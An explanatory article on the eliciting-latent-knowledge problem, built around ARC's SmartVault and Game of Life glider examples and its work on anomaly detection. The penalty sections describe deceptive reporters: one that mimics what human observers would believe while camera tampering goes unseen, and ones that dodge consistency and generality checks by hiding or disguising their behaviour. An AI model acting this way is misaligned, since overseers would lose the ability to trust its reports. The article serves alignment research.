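# Pointing at a concept inside a learned model: gliders and the problem of eliciting latent knowledge

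## What does it mean to point at a concept inside a learned model?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a trained machine-learning model to report what it represents about the world, including things that its human overseers cannot see. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, posed the problem under that name in December 2021. Much of the difficulty lies in connecting the things people talk about, such as diamonds, rooms and burglars, to the numbers inside the model. A model trained on sensor data holds large arrays of numbers, and training shapes them only so far as they improve the model's predictions. If a prediction depends on whether a diamond is in a room, something in the numbers has to vary with the diamond's presence, but it need not be in one place or have a label.

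Pointing at a concept inside a model means giving a rule, exact enough for a computer to apply, that determines from the model's internal state whether the human word applies. ARC's simplest worked example uses the concept "glider" from the Game of Life, a mathematical toy world. A glider is a small pattern that moves across a grid. The practical problem that motivates this example involves a vault.

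### A diamond on camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical building, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond with many sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the actuators, so an AI system operates them. The system is built around a predictor, a model trained to forecast what the camera will show, given the footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions. People judge whether the forecast footage looks good. Another model learns to imitate their judgments, and a procedure searches for action sequences whose forecast footage scores well.

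A plan that stops the burglar and keeps the diamond on its pedestal can score the same as one in which the diamond is gone and the camera shows a picture of it or a fake. Many candidate plans are too complicated for a person to follow step by step, so the owner can only judge by the footage, which is the same in both cases. Extra cameras help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues choose not to rely on them, partly because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat every camera, and partly because they think it unstable to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from one's own security system.

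The predictor, though, gets the footage right in both cases. A forecast of what a hacked camera will show would be wrong if it ignored the hacking, so the model has to represent the hacking in some form. Christiano and colleagues say that the model "knows" about the tampering in this sense. They don't define knowledge formally. Their informal test is whether some feature of the model's computation tracks the fact in question and improves the model's predictions by doing so. The test is loose, but they care about clear-cut cases, where the diamond is plainly no longer in the building.

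ARC therefore proposes adding a reporter, a component that answers questions in ordinary language using the predictor's internal state. ARC pictures it as a second output attached to the same network. Asked whether the diamond is on the pedestal, a good reporter (a "direct translator") would translate the predictor's own representation of the diamond into an answer. A bad reporter (a "human simulator") would work out what a person watching the footage would conclude and give that as its answer.

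*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines ELK as the problem of designing a training strategy that yields a capable AI system which honestly reports its beliefs. "Latent" here means not directly observed by whoever is asking; the system that answers may or may not observe the thing directly. In one of the paper's examples, a drone streams its laser range-finder data to a human operator. Both receive the same points, and the shapes of the surrounding objects are latent for both, but the drone's model can infer those shapes and the operator cannot. A better model of the world is therefore enough for ELK to arise, even when the predictor and the asker have the same data. The paper also points out that developers can reward or penalise an answer only on the basis of variables they observe, so if they cannot tell whether the diamond is there,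 no training signal can depend directly on whether it is.

### Two pictures of one world

In this literature, an ontology is the set of things from which a person or a model builds a picture of the world. Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" for the special case of ELK in which the predictor reasons with a probabilistic model that corresponds somehow to the human one, so the main remaining task is to find the correspondence. When ARC announced the work, it called learning this mapping the core difficulty.

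Sometimes the mapping is easy. A person may think of the diamond as inside the vault, in a robber's pack, or out of the country, while the predictor stores what is at each point in space. A short procedure can translate between the two by searching the points for the diamond and looking up which of the three regions it is in. Counting the people in a room would take a much longer procedure if the model represented only atoms or fields. Christiano and colleagues worry most about predictors whose inner workings are messy and contain nothing a person would recognise as an abstraction. They were unsure whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of what remained of the ELK problem.

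In an earlier forum post, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano had put the mapping into symbols. The human's world-model has four parts: a set S of possible histories of the world, described in human terms; a probability distribution P over those histories; a set Ω of possible observations, such as videos; and a function O that gives the observation each history would produce. The AI's world-model has the same form, with its own histories S′, distribution P′ and observation function O′, and shares only Ω with the human's. What the human wants is a function c that takes a history in S′ to the matching history in S. The intended answer to a question q, given observations ω, is then

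IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω))).

Read from the inside out, the formula takes the machine's histories that fit the observations, weighted by their probability, translates each one into human terms with c, and computes the answer to the question from the result. The function c discards a good deal of information. For example, if the machine's histories include bacteria and the human's do not, c drops the bacteria and keeps only the fact that Alice is "sick".

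The predictor makes its forecasts using P′ and O′, without using c. It can therefore be arbitrarily accurate while c remains unknown, and checking its forecasts against the camera will not reveal c, however many we check. Pointing at "diamond" means supplying the part of c that concerns diamonds.

### The glider

The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised, makes all of this small enough to inspect. Its world is an endless grid of square cells, each alive or dead, and each cell has eight neighbours. Every cell updates at the same moment, under three rules:

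- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive.
- Every other cell is dead at the next step.

Richard Guy, who was helping Conway's group track the evolution of another pattern by hand, found the glider in the autumn of 1969. According to *Glider*, an article in the online encyclopedia LifeWiki, he called the others over to look at "a piece that's walking". It consists of five live cells inside a three-by-three box. Here is one, alone in empty space, over four steps (# for a live cell, a dot for a dead one):

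```
Step 0     Step 1     Step 2     Step 3     Step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

In the first step, the topmost live cell and the cell at the left end of the row of three die, because each has only one live neighbour. The other three live cells have two or three live neighbours each and survive. Two dead cells have exactly three live neighbours and come alive: the one at the left end of the second row, and the one just below the middle of the row of three. There are again five live cells, in a new shape. Three more steps restore the original shape, one cell to the right and one cell down. The glider repeats this for as long as nothing gets in its way. The cells stay in place while the pattern moves, and by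 step 8 it occupies none of the cells in which it began.

Gliders often appear when a grid starts with random cells. They also come from glider guns, larger patterns that release gliders as they repeat a cycle of states. A glider from a gun has the same five cells and motion as any other glider once it is clear of the gun.

### Gliders without a label

Suppose now that training has produced a predictor that simulates the grid cell by cell. Its state at each step is an array of zeros and ones, which it updates by counting each cell's neighbours. The array contains gliders whenever the grid does, but no variable in the program indicates that one is present. A glider can take any of four shapes in each of four diagonal directions, which makes sixteen arrangements, and it can appear anywhere on the grid. The program never checks for any of these arrangements and applies the same three rules to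 every cell, whether or not the cell is part of a glider. Someone who already knew the five-cell patterns could write a search for them in a few lines, but that search would be an addition to the model, and writing it requires knowledge that the observers lack.

In ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life*, Christiano imagines scientists who do not know the rules of the Game of Life. They see only two sensors, each of which reports at every step whether a single cell is alive, and they notice that the second often fires a fixed time after the first. They guess that some object travels between the two places and call it a "glider", without knowing that it consists of five cells. They can use the word before they can say what it refers to, and they want to find its referent inside a model trained to predict the sensors. Christiano chose the Game of Life because it is much simpler than real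 physics, and says that everything would apply just as well to finding "strawberry" in a model of quantum field theory.

A pair of sensor readings normally occurs because random cells happen to form a glider, the path ahead of it is clear, and it crosses the first sensor and then the second. The scientists mean the glider, but what they can readily specify is whatever normally produces such readings, which includes how the glider formed. The two meanings agree on every case as long as every glider arises from random cells. They differ when a glider gun sends an ordinary glider across the sensors. Most people would still call it a glider, but a rule based on the whole usual history would exclude it because it didn't form from random cells. Christiano therefore asks how the scientists could pick out gliders without "pointing to the entire causal process that produces" the readings.

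The vault example has the same structure. If the AI system protects the diamond in a way nobody has seen before, the diamond is still in the vault, and the owner wants the reporter to confirm it. If a convincing fake is on the pedestal instead, the owner wants the reporter to reveal that. A reporter that recognised only the usual chain of events would flag both cases as problems, so it would be of little use for choosing among unfamiliar plans.

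The grid example leaves out some of what makes the vault problem hard. The scientists' sensors sit outside the world they measure, so patterns of cells can trigger them in misleading ways but can't break into them. ARC calls the sensors "supernatural" and holds that building them out of cells would add a lot of complexity without changing the analysis. An earlier, more cautious version of the example treated the problem as harder for real people and cameras, because they are part of the world they observe.

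### How the illustration developed

That earlier version is *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, an unsigned, undated blog post. It followed a week of work with Christiano on one of the problems in his world-model post. One diagram's file name contains the date 25 June 2021, which suggests that the text dates from the middle of that year. The human in it sees the world roughly as a camera would, in frames of a thousand by a thousand pixels. Each pixel gives the number of live cells in a square ten million cells on a side, and a new frame arrives every hundred million steps. From these counts the human builds a theory with three kinds of object: "still life", "soup" and gliders. The problem is a soup that regulates its own cell count so that it looks like still life, which would let an intruder through a wall that looks intact. Glider guns do appear in the post, but the human's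 theory doesn't include them. The human mistakes a gun for soup, expects soup to emit a glider occasionally, and so gives almost no probability to the billion gliders that the AI forecasts.

The ELK report was announced on 14 December 2021, according to *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a topic page on the discussion forum LessWrong. An appendix to the report reworks the example in code. The predictor keeps a probability distribution over whole histories of the grid that obey the rules, discards the histories that conflict with the observed cell counts, and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The humans have a short catalogue of objects with typical sizes and habits. It calls the glider D and describes it as an object of size five that moves diagonally and emerges from "Active" regions on 2% of steps. A D at position (4, 10) at time 30 will be at (5, 11) at time 34, as in the diagram above.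 To find the probability of a D at some place and time, the reporter that Christiano and colleagues want looks up the cell pattern for D and adds up the probabilities of all the histories that have the pattern there.

This appendix doesn't mention glider guns, but one would make no difference to that reporter, because a lookup table from D to a pattern of five cells accepts any glider, whatever produced it. The appendix treats such a table as possible and asks whether it would be more complicated, or slower to use, than imitating human inference.

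*Finding gliders in the game of life* came a year later; LessWrong's *Cellular automata* lists it under 1 December 2022, with Christiano as its author. In this post, the scientists have no table and no pattern to match. They have only a regularity in two streams of readings and a model that reproduces it, and they try to identify the glider through the reason for that regularity. This kind of reason goes back to the start of the simulation, so the definition comes to include the glider's origin. That makes a glider gun a problem in the post, though it was harmless in the appendix.

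## Why do labelled examples not settle what "glider" means?

People usually teach a word to a machine-learning system with labelled examples. For gliders, they would watch a grid, mark where they thought a glider was, and train the reporter until its answers matched theirs. But two reporters can match every label and still give different answers in other cases. Christiano and colleagues wrote two such reporters as short programs in the Game of Life appendix to their ELK report.

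### Two programs that fit the same labels

The humans in the appendix see only the total number of live cells in each square of 1,000 by 1,000 cells. They explain changes in these totals with a catalogue of seven kinds of object. Two of these, "Active" and "Stable", are catch-all categories for patterns the humans can't identify. Active regions grow and shrink at random, and Stable ones stay still. A is a still object of four cells, B has three cells and moves back and forth, C flickers between six and eight cells, D is the glider, and E has thirteen cells and travels along rows or columns. If one square's total drops by five and the next square's total rises by five, the humans infer that a D has crossed the boundary.

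Suppose somebody asks whether a certain square contains a D at time 500. Both reporters start with the predictor's possible histories of the grid, each with its probability. The direct translator uses its table of cell patterns to pick out the histories with a D in that square at that time and adds up their probabilities.

The human simulator starts from the same histories but goes through what people would see:

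1. Take one cell history and compute the totals that the humans would observe in it.
2. Find all the object histories, written in terms of A, B, C, D and so on, that would produce those totals, and weight each by how likely the humans think it is.
3. Add up the weights of the object histories that have a D in the square at time 500.
4. Multiply the result by the probability of the cell history.
5. Do the same for every other cell history and add up the results.

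After the first step, the cells themselves play no further part.

Suppose a square contains only one A, so its total is four. A glider flies in, and the total rises to nine. The humans infer an A and a D, the cell histories contain the pattern for D, and both reporters answer that there is a D. Now suppose the glider hits the A, and the wreckage happens to keep the total at nine. If the predictor has worked out the cells from earlier totals, its histories contain the collision, and the direct translator answers that there is no D. The humans still see nine. In their theory, a collision produces an Active region, whose total would normally vary, so a steady nine suggests that the two objects missed each other. The human simulator therefore answers that the D is still there. A glider moves one cell every four steps, so it can take nearly 4,000 steps to cross the square, and during that time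 the totals give the humans no reason to change their minds.

Christiano and colleagues train the reporter only on questions that people feel sure they can answer. Where people are right, both programs answer correctly and so have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces. If a case like the collision gets into the training data, people will label it "yes", and the direct translator's answer will count as the mistake in training.

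Hindsight improves the labels without removing this problem. In *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, people answer questions such as whether a glider will be in a certain place in 20 frames, but only after watching those frames. Their labels are better than any forecast they could have made. But they see only cell counts, so the soup that regulates its own count still fools them.

### The label comes at the end of a chain

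*Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes a similar difficulty with strawberries. One person puts objects on a pedestal in front of an AI system's webcam, and another presses a button when they see a strawberry there. Each label comes at the end of a chain of events in which a farm grows the strawberry, the first person carries it to the pedestal, and the second person recognises it and presses the button. The trainers mean the strawberry, but "things from strawberry farms", "things that make the second person think of strawberries" and "whatever gets the button pressed" may fit the labels just as well. Similarly, if every labelled glider formed from random cells, the labels can't exclude a rule that requires gliders to form that way.

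Yudkowsky argues that if the system understands later events in the chain, rules about those events will fit the labels better. Suppose the second person slips on a banana peel and accidentally presses the button for a scarf. A rule about pressure on the button accounts for that label, while no fact about strawberries does. Letting the system test its rules by experiment makes the problem worse. It can put a convincing plastic strawberry on the pedestal, the person will press the button, and the result will support the wrong rule. Banning the system from modelling the person might fail too, because it could learn properties of the object so complicated that they amount to a model of the person's reactions. Yudkowsky still thought that machine-learning methods might be able to handle the problem.

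Christiano and colleagues consider labelling errors easier to handle than the tie between the direct translator and the human simulator. Trainers could penalise an answer only when a person confidently judges it worse than an alternative. An AI critic could point out how a label might be wrong, so that people abstain when in doubt. If 10,000 examples are enough to train a good reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 should do little harm. But removing errors does not break the tie, because the human simulator does as well as the direct translator even when every label is correct.

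Better-informed labels might rule out a reporter that only imitates human observers. In the vault, a trusted person could operate the actuators, try to fool the people watching the camera, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while the observers check for flaws 12, 17 and 90, find no sign of them, and conclude that all is well. The operator's label would rule out a reporter that imitated these observers. It would not rule out one that imitated an observer who checked for all hundred flaws, even though that reporter would still miss an attack that relied on physics unknown to any human.

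AI assistants could teach the operator more physics, but a system that could explain everything the predictor has learned might take far more compute to train than the predictor itself. Christiano and colleagues want a method that adds little compute. They also discuss imitative generalization, a speculative method that searches for the change to people's own model of the world that would most improve their predictions. The best model may not contain diamonds or robbers at all, and people who adopted it could not use it to label questions about diamonds. Alignment researchers call a related difficulty the pointers problem, which is that the things people value are parts of their own picture of the world. In the Game of Life, the humans could predict everything perfectly, given the exact rules and the state of every cell, and still have to work out which cells make up a D.

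### Which program is simpler?

If both reporters fit the labels equally well, which one training produces depends on what else the training procedure favours. It might favour small programs or fast ones, so Christiano and colleagues compare the two reporters on size and speed.

The direct translator's size comes from its table of cell patterns. A pattern with twice as many cells takes twice as much space, unless it has some regularity that allows a shorter description. The human simulator has to store the humans' theory, which includes the sizes and movements of the objects and the rates at which they appear. Christiano and colleagues expect this theory to grow more slowly than the number of cells. If D had a million cells, the table would have to record all of them, while the humans' entry for D might only change from "size 5" to "size 1,000,000". For large enough objects, the direct translator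 could therefore be the bigger program.

For the actual glider, the direct translator is probably the smaller one. Nine bits record which cells are alive in a three-by-three box, so all sixteen arrangements of a glider fit into 144 bits. The direct translator also needs no theory of how gliders move or where they come from, whereas the human simulator needs the whole catalogue even for a question about D alone. Active and Stable complicate the comparison slightly, because neither corresponds to a particular pattern. The direct translator would need a short rule for them, such as whether any cell in the region changes from one step to the next.

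The appendix is therefore a counterexample only if the objects are large. Everyday objects are large if we count atoms instead of cells. A one-carat diamond, for example, contains about 10²² atoms. A short description might be enough to recognise a diamond, because its atoms sit in a regular lattice, but it is harder to imagine a similarly short description for recognising a strawberry or a burglar.

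The comparison of running times is similar. The direct translator has to match every cell of the pattern, so its running time grows in proportion to the pattern's size. Christiano and colleagues assume that people who live among larger objects would also observe the world more coarsely, so the time needed for human inference grows more slowly. This estimate covers only growth rates. For every cell history, the human simulator also has to consider every object history that might explain the totals, and there could be an enormous number of them. The objects might have to be very large before the human simulator became the faster program.

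A predictor of real video would already contain some model of people, because people appear in the footage. The human simulator might reuse that model, which would make the simulator even smaller. Christiano and colleagues set this possibility aside because preventing the reuse would not stop a reporter from learning its own model of people.

### Penalties for the wrong reporter

Developers can change what training favours by adding a penalty to the loss:

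total loss = loss on the answers + λ × penalty,

where the number λ sets the weight of the penalty. If both reporters answer the training questions equally well, training should prefer the one with the smaller penalty. Christiano and colleagues look for a penalty that always falls more heavily on the human simulator, and find a counterexample to each one they try.

Christiano and colleagues first compare the complexity of the two reporters. The human simulator has to contain the humans' whole model of the world, while the direct translator only has to connect human concepts to the predictor's variables. Developers could widen this difference by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamonds are. But the human model stays the same size, while the translation can get longer as the predictor's model becomes larger and less like the human one. At some point even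 a translator for one question would be bigger than the human simulator. They concede that the physical world is only finitely complex, so their example can't grow without limit.

A penalty on computation time should favour the direct translator, which can look up the results of inference the predictor has already done, over the human simulator, which has to run human inference for each question. But if the predictor's model had 10¹³ variables, the lookup alone could take longer than human inference. Harder training questions would slow the human simulator down, but they help only if the direct translator can answer them, and both might fail on something like an encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less discouraging than the earlier ones, and left open whether a clever choice of training questions could make direct translation faster.

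Another idea uses the order in which the predictor computes things. It computes the video last, and the human simulator needs the video, while the direct translator can read off the diamond's location earlier. Developers could therefore penalize a reporter for its own computation plus all the computation behind the variables it reads. If a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen that later rips, the direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft. The human simulator can answer only after the predictor has worked out whether anything on the video will reveal the theft.

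In the counterexample, a more careful robber first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the predictor has inferred the tampering, it is certain that people will not believe a theft happened, but still unclear whether one will happen. Suppose a reporter answers "safe" as soon as it can show either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. It can answer at this point, sooner than an honest reporter can, and it is wrong whenever the robber steals the diamond.

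Christiano and colleagues also consider penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. A direct translator might detect a diamond by checking whether variables 38 and 187 of one particular predictor are equal. The same check would produce gibberish with most other predictors. The human simulator reads only the video, so it works with any predictor that represents video in the same way, and the penalty would apply to it. But a bad reporter could avoid the penalty by storing a description of the intended predictor, checking a few details against it before each answer, and giving nonsense answers if they don't match. This reporter would work with only one predictor, though storing the description would make it larger.

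In the Game of Life, that penalty can be very small. A predictor that simulates the grid may have to track an immense number of cells, but its laws take only three lines to write. It also has to specify which starting grids are likely, and in a world with people in it that specification would be long, because it would include everything the predictor knows about human psychology. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this is enough to make the penalty work, but they consider the question open.

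The remaining penalty is for inconsistency across cases. Suppose a plan has a harmless-looking feature X, such as repeated access to one memory location, that is actually the first step in corrupting the camera. When X is present, the predictor gives tampering a 49% chance and a successful defence of the diamond a 1% chance, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. The humans notice X but give tampering only a 1% chance. When they see a diamond that looks safe, they therefore consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely, and either one is enough to explain what they see. Over all cases with X, the human simulator reports tampering about 25% of the time, a successful defence about 25% of the time, and almost never both. If the two events were independent, they would coincide in about 6% of cases. The direct translator reports them as independent, so a penalty for reports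 that almost never coincide would penalize the human simulator.

A bad reporter could avoid the penalty by starting from the human simulator's answers, searching for such patterns and adjusting the answers to hide them. It would need to know which way the humans' expectations are wrong. A model only twice the size of the humans' own might be enough to work that out, and would take little compute to run compared with a predictor 10¹² times as large. Christiano and colleagues consider this argument far from conclusive and think a better consistency check may exist.

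Some checks are too easy to pass. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* considers a rule for c, the translation from the machine's states to the human's. Translating a state and then advancing the human model by one step should give the same result as advancing the machine's model and then translating. In symbols,

P(c(s′)) = c(P′(s′)),

where P and P′ here stand for one step of the human's and the machine's model. A translation that sends every state of the grid to an empty grid satisfies this perfectly, because an empty grid stays empty.

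The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then offered prizes for other ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals in January and February 2022 and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Several submissions contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered.

### Guaranteeing an answer beyond the examples

Some readers of the ELK report doubted that any automatic method could succeed with labels from a narrow range of cases. Suppose that people can label a set of easy cases perfectly, and that a method trained on them guarantees that its reporter never answers yes when the truth is no, and that it answers yes in at least one case outside the easy set. That answer must be correct, so people can add the new case to the easy set and train again, with a new predictor if necessary. Each round adds at least one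 case. If people can always find a predictor whose internal state contains what the next step needs, nothing stops the process before it covers the full set of cases, though the argument does not show that it would ever get that far.

The readers who made this argument found its conclusion hard to believe. How people extend a word to unfamiliar cases depends on what they care about. If a procedure turned every molecule of a diamond into its mirror image, the owner would still have the diamond. If the same procedure were applied to a dog, its organs would still work, but it couldn't live on any food on Earth. Whether to call this dog healthy depends on what people want from a healthy dog, and labels for easy factual questions don't seem to contain that information.

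Other readers replied that a reporter doesn't have to settle every case. It could answer "ambiguous" for the mirrored dog, and a planner could still choose a plan that clearly keeps the diamond safe. This fits the ELK report, which asks only for answers to clear questions about concrete things. The assumption that a suitable predictor can always be found also becomes harder to satisfy as the set of cases grows. If the set includes cases where the question's meaning is disputed, there was good reason to doubt the assumption from the start. Without it, the process might stop at the clear cases, even if people can't label all of them.

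Guaranteed extrapolation also faces an objection that doesn't depend on repeating anything. A learner can receive the same labels and the same other information in two settings, even though the right answer to some new case is yes in one and no in the other. A method that must never wrongly answer yes has to answer no to that case in both. "This pattern of five cells" and "this pattern of five cells, formed from random cells" can fit the same labels and the same predictor. A method with such a guarantee would have to reject a glider made by a glider gun, unless it had information besides the labels about which of these concepts people meant.

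## How can the reason for a correlation be used to find gliders?

When labels can't settle a word's meaning, people can still examine the model. In its post on finding gliders, ARC does this without labeling any gliders. It looks for the reason the model's computation reproduces the regularity in the sensor readings, then checks whether the same reason applies in a new case.

ARC's related post, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, distinguishes two kinds of reason for a model's prediction. The first is that training fitted the model to a world where the predicted thing happens. This is true of every accurate prediction, so it can't be used to distinguish one case from another. The second, which is the kind ARC wants, is a mechanistic account of how the finished model's particular computation turns its inputs into the pattern, ignoring how the model came about.

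### Two sensors, 25 cells apart

ARC places sensors A and B on a diagonal, 25 cells apart. A glider moves one cell every four steps, so it takes 100 steps to get from A to B. Each run lasts 1,000 steps and gives the scientists 1,000 bits from each sensor. They notice that B often fires exactly 100 steps after A and call this an A-B pattern.

ARC supposes that each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors were independent, A-B patterns would occur on 0.1% × 0.1% = 0.0001% of steps. In the example they occur on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often. So B fires on one step in a thousand overall, but on one in ten of the steps that come 100 steps after A fires. These rates are illustrative, not measurements from a real grid.

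The scientists train a generative model on a large collection of such readings. It learns to turn a string of random bits into a pair of sensor records that resemble the real ones. ARC supposes that the trained model does this by simulating the Game of Life. The model uses the random bits to fill a large grid, giving each cell a 10% chance of being alive, then applies the rules for 1,000 steps and outputs the states of two cells. The scientists can read every number in this computation, but they don't know what the numbers stand for.

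### A first estimate

ARC explains the surplus of A-B patterns with a heuristic argument, which estimates a quantity by treating events as independent until someone gives a reason to link them. A new reason can change the estimate. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) is an attempt to make this reasoning rigorous, but the glider example needs only very simple arguments.

The simplest one treats all cells as independent at every step and asks how likely a cell is to be alive. ARC gives about 5% after one step and about 0.75% after two, without showing the working, so the sums here are a reconstruction. A cell has eight neighbours, and at the start each is alive with probability 0.1. The binomial formula gives the chance that exactly two or exactly three of them are alive:

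```
two live neighbours:    28 × 0.1² × 0.9⁶ = 0.149
three live neighbours:  56 × 0.1³ × 0.9⁵ = 0.033
```

The numbers 28 and 56 count the ways to choose two or three cells out of eight. Under the rules, a live cell survives in either case, and a dead cell comes alive only in the second:

```
alive and survives:      0.1 × (0.149 + 0.033) = 0.018
dead and comes alive:    0.9 × 0.033           = 0.030
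alive after one step:                            0.048
```

This is ARC's 5%, and apart from the rounding it is exact, because the random bits really do set the starting cells independently.

For any density p of live cells, with q = 1 − p, the same calculation gives a next density of 84p³q⁶ + 56p⁴q⁵, the formula in *On patterns and dynamics of Rule 22 cellular automaton* (2020). Starting from 4.8%, it gives 0.71% for the second step, and starting from the rounded 5% it gives 0.80%, so ARC's figure lies between the two. The third step gives about 0.003%, and the fourth about two cells in a trillion. The density falls this fast because the formula is close to 84p³ when p is small.

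Real grids don't empty like this, because the cells are no longer independent at the second step and the estimate goes wrong. Two adjacent cells share six of the nine cells that determine each one's next state, so live cells tend to form groups. At a density of 5%, the formula gives a live cell less than a 6% chance of surviving the next step. But in a two-by-two block of live cells, each cell has exactly three live neighbours, so the block survives unless something disturbs it.

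Players call the blocks and other lasting remains "ash". According to LifeWiki's *Soup*, experiments that start with 25% to 50% of cells alive end with ash at a density of about 2.87%. The formula fails there too, but in the opposite direction, because it approaches a stable density of 37% from any start in that range. If the starting density is below a threshold just under 20%, the formula's density falls to zero. Physicists call this a mean-field calculation, and *Conway's game of life is a near-critical metastable state in the multiverse* (2014) makes the same simplification by neglecting correlations between sites.

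ARC keeps the estimate anyway, because a better one would complicate the example without changing its point. An argument that treats all cells as independent also treats the two sensors as independent, so it predicts that A-B patterns occur at a rate of 0.0001%, the product of the two firing rates. It doesn't explain why they occur more often than that.

### Adding the glider

ARC improves the argument by describing a series of events that would lead to an A-B pattern.

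1. The starting grid happens to contain a glider on the diagonal, heading from A towards B.
2. Every cell that the glider meets on its way is empty.
3. The rules then carry the glider over A and, 100 steps later, over B.

ARC puts the chance of the first event at about 0.004% per cell. It doesn't show this calculation either, but the number matches a simple count. The chance that five particular cells are all alive is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. Four of a glider's sixteen arrangements head in the right direction, one for each shape the glider passes through, and 4 × 0.001% = 0.004%. The second event looks likely because, under the first estimate, almost every cell is dead within a few steps. The third is certain once the other two have happened, because it follows from the rules.

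ARC concludes that A-B patterns should occur on about 0.004% of steps. The figures now compare as follows:

| | Rate of A-B patterns |
|---|---|
| Sensors independent | 0.0001% |
| With the glider argument | 0.004% |
| In the readings | 0.01% |

The new estimate is forty times the old one but still less than half the observed rate. ARC calls it "still not very good" and easy to improve. It omits gliders that form at later steps, when debris from the starting grid collides, which lowers the estimate. It also assumes that the glider's path is clear, which raises it. Each time a glider moves one cell diagonally, up to nine new cells come within its reach, so the trip from A to B involves up to 225 cells. If ash at LifeWiki's density were scattered at random, all of those cells would be dead in about one attempt in 700. Real ash comes in clumps with gaps between them, which improves the odds,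 but the path is still much less safe than the rough argument assumes.

The 0.004% is imprecise in two further ways, so it is good only to an order of magnitude. First, it requires five cells to be alive but doesn't require any to be dead. Second, it treats a chance per cell as a rate per step, although any of the five live cells can set off a sensor, in any of the four shapes. A glider can therefore be on sensor A in twenty ways at a given moment, each with a probability of 0.001%, for a total of 0.02%. If the other four cells of the glider's box and the sixteen cells around the box must all be dead at the start, the rate falls to about 0.0024%.

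A more accurate number is not necessarily a better explanation. In the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues point out that the simplest reason for any regularity is "just because", which means running the whole computation on many inputs and checking that the regularity appears. Running the generative model a billion times would give a very precise rate of A-B patterns, but it wouldn't help to identify which patterns came from gliders. The report gives a more useful kind of reason in its diamond example. Suppose one artificial neuron represents "diamond in the room at 10 minutes", another represents "diamond in the room at 11 minutes", and a strong enough connection links them. That connection explains the model's prediction that diamonds tend to stay where they are. The glider argument is useful in the same way, because it refers to particular events inside the model.

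### From an argument to a detector

ARC reduces the argument to two conditions. X is that the five cells of a glider appear, and Y is that nothing gets in the glider's way. According to the argument, X and Y often happen together and lead to an A-B pattern. To classify a new A-B pattern, a program checks whether X and Y both happened in that run. If they did, the argument captures the pattern, and the program attributes it to a glider. Otherwise, the program attributes it to coincidence or some other mechanism.

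Suppose A fires at step 40 and B at step 140. A glider travels ten cells in 40 steps, so the program looks about ten cells back from A along the diagonal in the starting grid. It checks whether five live cells there form one of the shapes that would reach A at step 40. Then it follows the path through the simulation and checks that the cells ahead were dead each time the glider arrived. Both checks use only the model's record of the run.

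These checks can fail even when the sensor readings are the same. Suppose one glider sets off A and a different one sets off B 100 steps later. If the glider at A was heading somewhere else, X is false, and if it was heading for B and hit debris, Y is false. ARC proposes a similar case as a test for trained models, on a 100 by 100 grid with the sensors 50 cells apart. In every training example with the right delay, which is 200 steps here, a single glider crosses both sensors. At test time, two gliders happen to produce the same delay, and the detector has to distinguish this case from the training examples.

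Collisions can produce borderline cases. A glider might cross A and hit debris, and the collision might immediately produce a new glider that travels on to B. The people watching the sensors would see nothing unusual, but ARC expects its method not to count this as a glider, because the one that crossed A never reached B.

None of this requires knowing that a glider is five cells. X is a condition on certain entries in the model's arrays at step 0, and Y is a condition on other entries at later steps. A program can evaluate both without a definition of a cell, a glider or the Game of Life. The scientists need to supply the regularity they want explained and a model whose internal numbers they can record. X contains the table of cell patterns that the direct translator needed in the ELK report's appendix, because the A-B correlation depends on that table.

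In an example this small, the scientists could read the argument and work out what a glider is. ARC doesn't want the method to depend on that, because it doubts that people could do the same with an explanation of a messy system with trillions of parameters. It wants a procedure precise enough to run without relying on human understanding at any point.

The example skips one large step, which is finding the argument. ARC used its knowledge of the Game of Life to write the glider argument by hand, but the scientists would need a search that finds such an argument in an unfamiliar model. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* treats finding explanations as a separate task from checking cases against them, and calls finding them the natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk.

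ARC wants the detector to flag cases where the model reaches its output in an unusual way, whatever the input looks like. A starting grid might have a strange cluster of cells in a far corner, but if the cluster never comes near the diagonal, a glider can cross both sensors as usual. An ordinary-looking grid, meanwhile, can produce an A-B pattern by a rare route. A talk on the same programme, *Heuristic Arguments*, proposes to find the features of a model's internal activity that explain its good performance on the training data, and to look for outliers only in those features. Ordinary outlier detection may give every direction in that activity equal weight, although some affect the model's behaviour much more than others.

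### Coincidences, acorns and machines

So far the argument contains a single route to an A-B pattern. A search through a real model would probably find several. ARC gives an illustrative list:

- A glider travels from A to B, on 0.004% of steps.
- A and B fire by coincidence, on 0.0001% of steps.
- An acorn appears between the sensors and sets off both, on 0.000001% of steps.

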